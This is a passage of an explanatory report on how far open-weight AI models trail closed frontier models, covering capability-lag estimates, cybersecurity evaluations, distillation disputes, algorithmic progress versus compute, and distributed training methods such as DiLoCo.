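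Their argument is more convincing about future decisions. A foreign hospital or ministry choosing a system for the next ten years now knows that the US government can cut off an American model without warning. Moving to a Chinese company's hosted service would not remove that risk, because the Chinese government could cut off access instead. A model downloaded to local servers gives much better protection, and the American company Palantir recommended open-weight models to its customers for this reason. Cutting off hosted models more often makes open weights more attractive, and governments have the least control over open weights.

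### What other states can do

Most countries have no frontier developer to give orders to. Their simplest option is to adapt an open model, as Rio de Janeiro did. Just Security expects many governments to fit such models to their own languages and legal requirements. Neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off a model once another government has the weights and enough chips to run it, but that government still depends on a foreign company for the next model.

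A government that needs more than the open models offer has to bargain for access. China's commerce ministry has promised members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China has promoted, easier technology exports for shared projects and training. This could help poorer countries, but it also gives Beijing leverage over them, because it can withdraw the help. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have more to bargain with because their companies make lithography machines, chips and memory that American and Chinese developers need.

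The European Union can set conditions for selling AI in its large and wealthy market, which gives it influence over how foreign developers test and document their models, but not over whether those models stay available. Graylin and Rosenwasser give 2 August 2026 as the start date for the EU's enforcement powers over the most capable general-purpose models. Even if regulators had held those powers in June, they could not have used them to make Anthropic turn Fable 5 back on.

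## How far open models trail the closed frontier

An organisation that downloads an open-weight model so that no foreign government can cut off its access usually has to accept less capability than the best closed model offers. Researchers usually express the difference as a capability lag, and most estimates from 2026 fall between three and ten months. Much of that spread comes from which tests the researchers chose and how they calculated the lag.

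### How to count the months

Many estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which turns a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score. A simple average would be misleading, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few models have taken all of them. Instead, Epoch AI assumes that each model has an ability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

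1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

A model whose ability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%. If the slope (s) is steep, a little extra ability raises the score a lot. Epoch AI fits C, D and s to all the scores it has collected. On its arbitrary scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has an ability of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150.

An open model's lag is the time between its release and that of the first closed model to match or beat its score. In the table that Epoch AI published with its May 2026 estimate, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scores 151.60. GPT-5 falls just short of that, and the first closed model to reach it was Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.45. Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025 and K2.6 on 20 April 2026, so the lag was 153 days, or about five months.

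The lag between open and closed models changes from day to day. On 19 April, no open model had yet matched GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 255 days earlier. The next day, the open model K2.6 cut the lag by more than three months. The lag then grew by a day every day until a better open model appeared. An average over several months is therefore more informative than the figure for a single release.

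The scores also have wide margins of error. The range for K2.6 runs from 148.44 to 159.28, which includes the scores of all the leading closed models of the time. To allow for this, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times, each time from a random resample of the benchmark results. It counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. This generous rule gives an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. The average rises to six months if the open model simply needs the higher score.

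### Looking back and looking ahead

These figures measure how long ago closed models first reached the level open models have now, not how long open models will need to catch today's leader. If a closed developer makes a big leap, the measured lag does not change until an open model gets close to the new level.

Kimi K3 shows how different the two can be. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a blog post by scaling01 (2026), estimated K3's ECI at 155.53 from early test results soon after Moonshot announced the model. That estimate put K3 between GPT-5.3 Codex, from 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from 5 March, which made it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

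Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, was well ahead, with an estimated score of 161. Extending the trend in Moonshot's scores, scaling01 predicted that Moonshot would reach 161 on 23 December 2026, 8.6 months after the announcement. K3 appeared only 3.3 months into that period. The trend for Chinese models as a whole gave a date in March 2027, a gap of 11 months, with a 90% range of 8.7 to 14.4 months. Both forecasts assume that progress continues at its past rate.

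### General ability since 2023

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3 months. At times the gap had closed completely. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

The later estimate of four months does not show that open models have fallen further behind, because it lies well within the range of the earlier one. Epoch AI also changed its method, from averaging the lag over levels of ability in 2025 to averaging it over days in 2026.

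The gap in points avoids the generous rule for catching up. It averaged 8 points from January to May 2026. Since September 2024 the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so 8 points represent

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

of progress. By 1 September, after K3's release, Mozilla reported that the gap was down to 5 points, or about 4.3 months at the same rate.

Mozilla found almost the same lag using data from METR, a research organisation that measures the time horizons of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. Mozilla estimated that the time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months and that open models are 4.4 months behind. The best closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open models can (2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74).

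Open models' time horizon has been doubling faster than closed models', every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But an earlier extrapolation of this kind did not hold up. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a line to the shrinking gap on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another popular combined score, and the line reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin was sceptical of the result and repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks, where the average gap had stayed flat at just under five months.

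On 3 December, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's open model Ergo was 177 days behind.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, probably the best open model when it came out in June 2026, had about the same overall ability as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. That is a lag of six months, the same as Epoch AI's average under the stricter rule.

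### Why the choice of test matters

Developers can train a model on problems that closely resemble a public benchmark, which raises its score more than its general ability. Epoch AI sees some evidence that open developers do this more aggressively than closed ones, so its figures may understate the gap.

Before K3's release, researchers compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they set a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between a closed model first passing each threshold and an open model doing so. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions are harder to train on.

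The private figure may be too high. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, where a faulty set-up can lower the models' scores. OpenAI also had access to some material from FrontierMath, a supposedly private set of very hard mathematics problems, and this could have inflated closed models' scores. The true lag is probably between the public and private figures.

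K3's results varied just as much. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested advanced mathematics or cybersecurity. On FrontierMath, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older. On the Artificial Analysis index, where agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the weight, scaling01 put K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind.

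Open models also have a longer lag on some visual tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, describes a test that uses 60 photographs of IKEA furniture at different stages of assembly. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind.

### The lag in cybersecurity

Testers have paid particular attention to hacking because nobody can withdraw an open model that turns out to be good at it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on two kinds of task in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. CAISI included cybersecurity in its tests of GLM-5.2. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported results from a version of the ECI that uses only cybersecurity benchmarks.

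| Test | Open model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, 70 short tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, long simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Barry, cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 | The closed frontier as a whole | 6–7 months |

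The short tasks cover skills such as finding vulnerabilities and breaking weak encryption, at levels from beginner to expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. In the long attack, a model must complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network with about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI also treats the long attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has far fewer of them.

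The lag seems to have shrunk, since it was six to ten months in AISI's tests of open models from January to September 2025. Barry's longer figure does not necessarily mean the lag has grown again, because the benchmarks were different. But AISI warned that it could not predict from its own result how soon open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen.

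Measuring the gap as a time lag also leaves out differences in price. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek-V4-Pro performed worse on this test, but someone could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.5.

### Chinese models and home computers

Every model that led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from the United States, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models were 7 months behind on average, with a gap that ranged from 4 to 14 months. The gap was longest in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April of that year.

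The Chinese lag was twice Epoch AI's estimate for open models over much the same period, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights. Part of the reason is that the estimate for open models includes American ones such as Llama 3.1, which the Chinese figure leaves out. Epoch AI also used a stricter rule for the Chinese figure, counting two models as level only if their scores were within one point. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, leaving out all non-Chinese open models made little difference after July 2024. K3's lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months is near the bottom of the historical range.

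Frontier ability takes longer to reach home computers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. This matters for control because few people can run the largest open models, such as K3, themselves. The finding is more than a year old, though, and the closed frontier has since moved towards agents that work on a task for hours. A small model that matches an old frontier score on exam questions may not be able to work on a task for that long.

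### Leaps, copies and unreleased models

Closed developers tend to make a leap, and others then work out how they did it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras based on these leaps and uses a different set of benchmarks for each. In the first, developers mainly made models bigger, and no open model passed OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024. The second began in September 2024 with o1-preview, which worked through problems step by step before answering. An updated version of DeepSeek-R1 caught up after 8.5 months. The third, the era of agents, began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Kimi K2.6 passed it after 4.8 months.

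Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open models need to catch up halves with each era. Three eras are not much evidence for a trend, and the result depends on which model starts the third. The paper uses Opus 4.5, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on its benchmarks, and open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2. If the third era starts with GPT-5.2, the last catch-up took about 70% as long as the one before.

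In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, by contrast, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and then grew. The comparison ended before GLM-5.2 and K3 came out, and it counted every score threshold instead of only the first model of each era. It is still unclear whether the lag is shrinking in the long run.

Benchmarks can also fail to measure what makes a model useful. K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose for the third era, but they and others at SemiAnalysis still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, partly because they think Anthropic's software around the model is better.

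All these lags count from a closed model's release, although its developer may have had it for months. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, 105 days before the company released Fable 5, a model of similar ability. An open model that matched Fable 5 would therefore look about three and a half months closer to Anthropic than it was. Such delays are not new, since OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after training it. Longer waits at closed developers therefore probably do not explain why some measured lags have shortened.

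### What a lag of months means for control

If open models are four to ten months behind closed ones, a company that wants help with routine programming and dislikes Anthropic's prices or rules can wait less than a year for an open model as good as today's Claude. There is a strong case that open communities have weakened the large developers' power over work that doesn't need the newest model.

A customer that always needs the best model available can't solve its problem by waiting for open models to catch up, because by the time one matches the closed model it wanted, the closed developers have a better one. Examples include a bank defending itself against attackers who use the latest models and a developer using AI to build its next model. A few closed developers still decide which of these customers get access and on what terms.

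A model behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. The best closed models were six or seven months ahead in hacking at the time, but that lead would not have protected anyone running an unpatched browser.

Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek may have caught up partly by copying the closed models ahead of them, so a short lag is weak evidence that they could reach the frontier on their own.

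## Whether copying and better methods can replace compute

Suppose one lab has ten times as much compute as another, and better methods cut the compute needed for any given result threefold every year. The smaller lab can match the larger one's current model once methods have improved tenfold, which takes

log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

A tenfold compute gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax combined. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, smaller labs would take about two years to make up that gap, yet the best open-weight models trail by only months. Either methods are improving much faster than that, or the smaller labs have other help, such as copying from larger ones.

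Part of the help is that smaller labs buy more chips too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute that goes into the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If both labs' compute grows at that rate, the smaller one gains a factor of 3 × 5 = 15 each year, and its lag falls to

log 10 ÷ log 15 ≈ 0.85 years,

or about ten months. That is at the top of the measured range, and it assumes the smaller lab can keep buying chips as fast as its richer rival. Epoch AI guesses that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese labs has changed little so far, but thinks export controls and the American building boom could widen it.

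### How fast methods improve

Threefold is one of the lower estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) derived it from the falling price of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' abilities with their training compute and put the central estimate at sixfold, with a range from no gain to 50-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracked the cheapest model to reach each level of ability and concluded that the gain might be 60-fold a year.

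After reviewing the evidence in February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* settled on tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. It called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and joked that the guess might depend on that morning's breakfast. The choice makes a big difference to how long a tenfold compute gap should last:

| Yearly gain from better methods | Lag if the smaller lab's compute stays fixed | Lag if both labs' compute grows fivefold a year |
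|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 40 months | 12 months |
| 3-fold | 25 months | 10 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 8 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 7 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 5 months |

The highest estimates probably include some gains from copying. When a small model learns from a large one's answers, a method called distillation, researchers usually count only the small model's training compute, which makes the method look more efficient than it was. Adding the benefits of distillation to a 60-fold estimate would therefore count some of them twice.

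Better methods include better training data as well as better algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and a tenfold yearly gain would make the later model about a million times more efficient. Epoch AI doubts that differences in their design could explain so large a gain, and thinks better training data accounts for much of it. But good data is expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it, including on practice tasks for their models, so a lab with little money may struggle to get good data as well as compute.

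Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis examined three ways for a lab to make up for having a tenth of its rivals' compute: inventing methods faster than they do, reproducing their methods, and training on the outputs of their models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller lab more than the larger one. If both become twice as efficient, the larger lab still has a tenfold advantage.

### Inventing methods with fewer chips

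A lab with few chips has a strong reason to save compute, and it can risk an untested design because it loses less if a training run fails. DeepSeek, for example, developed multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to process a long text.

Many important ideas have also taken little compute to test. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 training innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and eight H100s would have been enough for about half of them. The transformer's inventors used one machine with eight chips and about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, some 2,000 times less than Ai2 used for Olmicro 2.7B. The hardware requirement for innovations has roughly doubled each year, but even if that continues, a typical one in 2028 will need only about 1,000 H100s. Barnett concluded that American export controls are unlikely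 to slow the invention of new methods in rival countries.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. The catalogue counts the experiments in the paper that introduced each method, but leaves out failed attempts, most later tests on larger models, and methods that closed developers kept secret. The later tests matter because many ideas that look good at small scale stop working at large scale, according to a researcher who worked on GPT-4.5. Labs spend most of their compute on experiments, so a lab with ten times the compute can try many more ideas and test them at a more realistic scale.

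Automated research might reduce the compute that experiments need. *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026) describes a system that searches for new training methods by testing candidates on small amounts of data, then runs full trials of only the promising ones. A complete search for language-model training methods took thousands of GPU-hours. Ai2 used about 21,500 GPU-hours in its week on 128 chips for Olmicro, so a small lab could run such a search. A method that performs best at this scale could still fail in a frontier model.

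Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure whether more or better researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, they estimated the "elasticity of substitution" between research staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. A value above 1 means a lab can readily replace one with the other, while a value near 0 means it needs both in fixed proportions. Their first model gave 2.58. Their second, which assumed that useful experiments must grow along with frontier models, gave a value indistinguishable from 0. The data are too limited to show which model is right, because there are only 27 yearly observations and the compute figures involve a lot of guesswork. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still listed experimental compute as a possible bottleneck.

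There is better evidence that some inventions help large labs more. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the design they replaced. In their experiments, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient with 30 times more compute. They estimate that the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could explain (on a logarithmic scale). Anyone could adopt the transformer, but labs with more compute benefited more. However, the estimate extrapolates results from tiny models across about five orders of magnitude.

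Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked at 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to this equation:

ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder.

The period effect captures progress that all developers share. It rose by 0.69 between the first and last periods, which is worth as much as multiplying compute by

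10^(0.69 ÷ 0.79) ≈ 7.5.

The compute used to train the best model grew almost 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, but methods mattered much more for small models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold, and some developers were far more efficient than others.

The compute figures for large closed models are rough outside estimates, and the main analysis excludes reasoning models such as o1. Still, the results fit the fact that OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed the biggest ideas: modern transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Of the three routes, only invention could let a smaller lab overtake the leaders, but it probably favours the leaders.

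### Reproducing other labs' inventions

A lab that copies an invention avoids paying for the failed experiments that came before it. Ideas spread when employees change jobs and talk to one another, and a new product shows some of how it works. Just knowing that something is possible can persuade other labs to put serious effort into it.

In late 2020 DeepMind showed AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, but published few details. Within seven months, a small academic team built a similar program, RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, and used perhaps half as much compute. Reasoning models spread even faster. DeepSeek's R1 came out four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and, much more speculatively, that o1 took ten times as much.

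Copying still takes time and compute. Even a lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release might need three months for a new training run, while the rival kept improving. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which would make little sense if they could copy what works.

Leaders can copy too, and they have an advantage when the smaller lab publishes its methods and they do not. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) notes that OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and training in 2019 but published almost no comparable details about GPT-4 in 2023. Economists find that companies benefit from their competitors' research. In one study cited by Epoch AI, a company's market value rose by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10%.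 Market value is a different measure from compute, but the result doesn't suggest an effect large enough to cancel a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

### What distillation can transfer

Distillation most clearly helps smaller labs, because a leader has less to learn from a weaker model. In its original form, the smaller "student" model learns from the probabilities that the larger "teacher" assigns to every possible next token. An outside company usually sees only the teacher's answers and trains on those.

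DeepSeek's work with its own R1 gives the clearest picture of how well distillation works at different sizes. It used R1 to produce about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens, and trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on them. The results below come from two sets of competition mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
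|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-weight model scored 95% as high as R1 on MATH but only 69% as high on GPQA. The smallest model's GPQA score was little better than the 25% expected from random guessing. A small distilled model can learn a narrow skill very well without acquiring all of the larger model's knowledge.

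The savings in compute vary just as much. Epoch AI calculates that distillation from R1 cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score by a factor of several on GPQA and a hundred or more on MATH. The evidence for broader ability is indirect. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

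Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably makes up for a severalfold gap in compute, but not all of a tenfold one. If, for illustration, distillation cut the compute a smaller lab needs by a factor of four, a tenfold gap would shrink to 2.5-fold. With threefold yearly gains from better methods, the smaller lab would then lag by about ten months if its compute stayed fixed, or four months if both labs' compute grew fivefold a year. A modest saving from distillation, along with ordinary progress, could therefore produce lags like those that researchers measure.

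Distillation is also poor preparation for long tasks, which usually require large-scale reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts tasks and gets scores, which are used to adjust its weights so that it does better. Lambert has argued that a student model cannot gain everything this training provides from a teacher's answers, because it needs to learn from its own mistakes. A smaller lab therefore still has to build practice tasks and pay for the compute to run them. A model trained only by distillation also has little chance of overtaking its teacher.

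### The dispute over American models

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's answers. It said they had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service and its ban on use from China. MiniMax allegedly accounted for at least 10 million of these exchanges. If each had 10,000 tokens, a figure Lambert has suggested, MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, about 25 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1.

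Seven months later, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three companies Anthropic had named. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Stan's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that the advisory also lists the American models each company targeted. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and said it had made their models cheaper and faster to develop.

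The accusers object to the false accounts and intermediaries that the Chinese companies allegedly used to get answers the developers had refused to sell them. Anthropic calls distillation itself legitimate and notes that frontier labs routinely distil their own models, and the agencies also recognise the method as useful.

It is harder to establish how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models. The agencies probably go too far in calling it the core of the companies' strategy. A few billion tokens can teach a model to reason, as DeepSeek showed with Qwen, but only if the model is already strong. Even Olmicro 2.7B, a small model, was trained on 5.27 trillion tokens. Distillation can't explain how the Chinese companies built the models they then improved.

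There is little independent evidence of copying. Some researchers compare the words and phrases that different models use unusually often. One such comparison suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. But some people have similarly suspected Anthropic of using data from DeepSeek's models, and Epoch AI is unsure how seriously to take any of this.

Developers can make large-scale copying harder by checking who their customers are, watching for suspicious patterns of use, closing accounts and hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning. Sharing warnings would also help, because the companies allegedly spread their requests across many providers, so no single provider sees the whole pattern. None of these measures is likely to stop distillation completely, since a developer can't sell access to a model without showing customers some of its answers.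 Limiting the best models to a few trusted customers would protect those models better, but the developer would lose a lot of sales.

### Whether cheaper training closes the gap

Even without copying, better methods and cheaper chips spread existing abilities. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on the ImageNet test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of this change. More people can afford to reach a given level of ability (the "access effect"), and anyone who keeps spending the same amount can reach a higher one (the "performance effect"). A large company will therefore develop a new ability first, and will have a better one by the time an individual can afford to reproduce it.

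On this account, the leaders stay ahead unless they reach a point where further improvement is worth almost nothing. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left little to gain, so everyone else could catch up. Where there is still much to gain, the lead may even grow, because large companies have raised their spending faster than others and can keep their best methods secret.

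Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They start from a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's compute, C, to its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

The first term shrinks as compute grows, but each further reduction takes much more compute than the last. No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7. In the paper's example, two developers each start with $1,000 of compute. One keeps its budget constant, while the other multiplies its budget by about 3.6 every year. For both, hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and methods improve 2.8-fold.

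With these figures, the difference in loss peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years. After ten years it falls to about 0.09, even though the richer developer by then spends more than 300,000 times as much as the "meek" one. If the same held for useful abilities, a huge investment would give a developer only a temporary lead.

A small difference in loss can still matter a lot. After ten years in this example, the meek model's avoidable loss (the part above 1.7) is about seven times as large as the leader's. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that small differences could decide a contest between models. They are also unsure whether their argument applies to models that learn by reinforcement learning instead of by imitating human text. Their real-world evidence is mixed. The best cheap-to-run models were converging with the best models overall, but the gap between small and large models seemed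 constant or growing.

The paper's three authors returned to the problem a year later with two colleagues. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, prove that if a measure of performance has an upper limit, the gap between the two developers must eventually shrink to nothing. If it has no limit, the gap can last or keep growing. The same models can give both results. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and another 99.9%. On a single step they look almost equal. But the number of steps, *n*, that a model can complete in a row with a 50% chance of success is

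n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln(success rate per step),

which gives about 69 steps for the first model and 693 for the second. Someone who wants short pieces of code and checks each one will soon hardly notice the difference. Someone who wants a model to work alone for a week will notice it for much longer.

This also explains much of the disagreement between the two theories, because Pilz and colleagues expected smaller developers to catch up wherever there is a ceiling. The proof gives no timescale for catching up, and a leader can widen its lead for years first. It also assumes that smaller developers continue to benefit from some shared progress in hardware and methods.

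Fogelson and colleagues conclude that if an ability has a ceiling, using export controls to restrict a rival's compute only delays the day the rival catches up. The controls can preserve a lead in an ability that keeps improving with more compute, for as long as the rival cannot get the chips elsewhere.

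## Whether the chip bottleneck can be bypassed

A developer that cannot buy enough leading chips can try to link smaller clusters in different places, use Chinese chips, or smuggle or rent the restricted ones. How many chips it needs depends on what it is trying to do. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Anthropic about 1.2 million, but those totals include chips used for running experiments and serving customers.

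Training a single model takes much less. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that pre-training Kimi K3 took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming Moonshot used 35 trillion tokens. In theory, 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips could do that in five days. But the final run may take a fifth or less of the compute used to develop such a model, because the developer also has to test designs and data.

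### Training on scattered machines

In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips work on copies of the same model and exchange their proposed adjustments after every step. This requires very fast connections, so developers usually put the chips in one place. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed a method for clusters with slow connections between them:

1. Each cluster starts with a copy of the same model and its own share of the training text.
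2. It trains its copy for 500 steps without contacting the others.
3. It calculates how far each weight has moved, and the clusters average these changes.
4. A single shared update moves the original model in the average direction, with some momentum carried over from earlier rounds.
5. Every cluster gets the updated model and starts the next round.

Suppose a weight starts at 0.50, and two clusters move it to 0.56 and 0.52. The average change is +0.04, so the shared update raises the weight.

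The main experiment lasted 64,000 steps. Ordinary training would have needed an exchange after each one, but DiLoCo needed only

64,000 ÷ 500 = 128 exchanges.

Douillard and colleagues compared the results by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better:

| Method | Exchanges | Training time | Compute | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 0 | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
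| Eight workers, exchanging at every step | 64,000 | 1× | 8× | 15.30 |
| Eight workers with DiLoCo | 128 | 1× | 8× | 15.02 |
| One worker, eight times as many steps | 0 | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did slightly better than training with constant communication, and lengthening the interval between exchanges from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

The largest model in these experiments had 400 million weights, and K3 has 7,000 times as many. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that later versions, including the open-source OpenDiLoCo, worked for models with up to 10 billion weights. Training a 10-billion-weight model on as much text as Ai2's Olmicro 2.7B would take about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1/75 of the estimate for K3. Larger distributed runs may have followed, but applying these results at K3's scale requires a large extrapolation.

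DiLoCo also doesn't let a developer replace a few big clusters with many tiny ones. Going from 8 workers to 64 used eight times as much compute but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. Each copy of the model should ideally sit on chips with fast connections between them, as *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) explains. The workers also exchange large amounts of data. At 16 bits per weight, the changes to a model the size of K3 would total 5.6 terabytes and take about 75 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

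Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pre-training. Most of the work is generating answers to practice tasks, which separate copies of the model can do without contacting one another. A central cluster can then use the answers to adjust the weights and periodically send out a new version. But each site needs enough memory to run the whole model, and somebody has to pre-train it first.

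Before a frontier developer could rely on distributed training, somebody would have to show that it works at K3's scale or beyond without wasting much compute. The developer would still need about as many chips as it would for training at a single site. DiLoCo is most useful to a developer that already has large clusters in several places, perhaps because no single site has enough electricity. The clusters can use different types of chip.

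### Chinese chips

Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's four-year-old H100. The best version of the Ascend 950, the 950DT, roughly matches the H100 in memory bandwidth.

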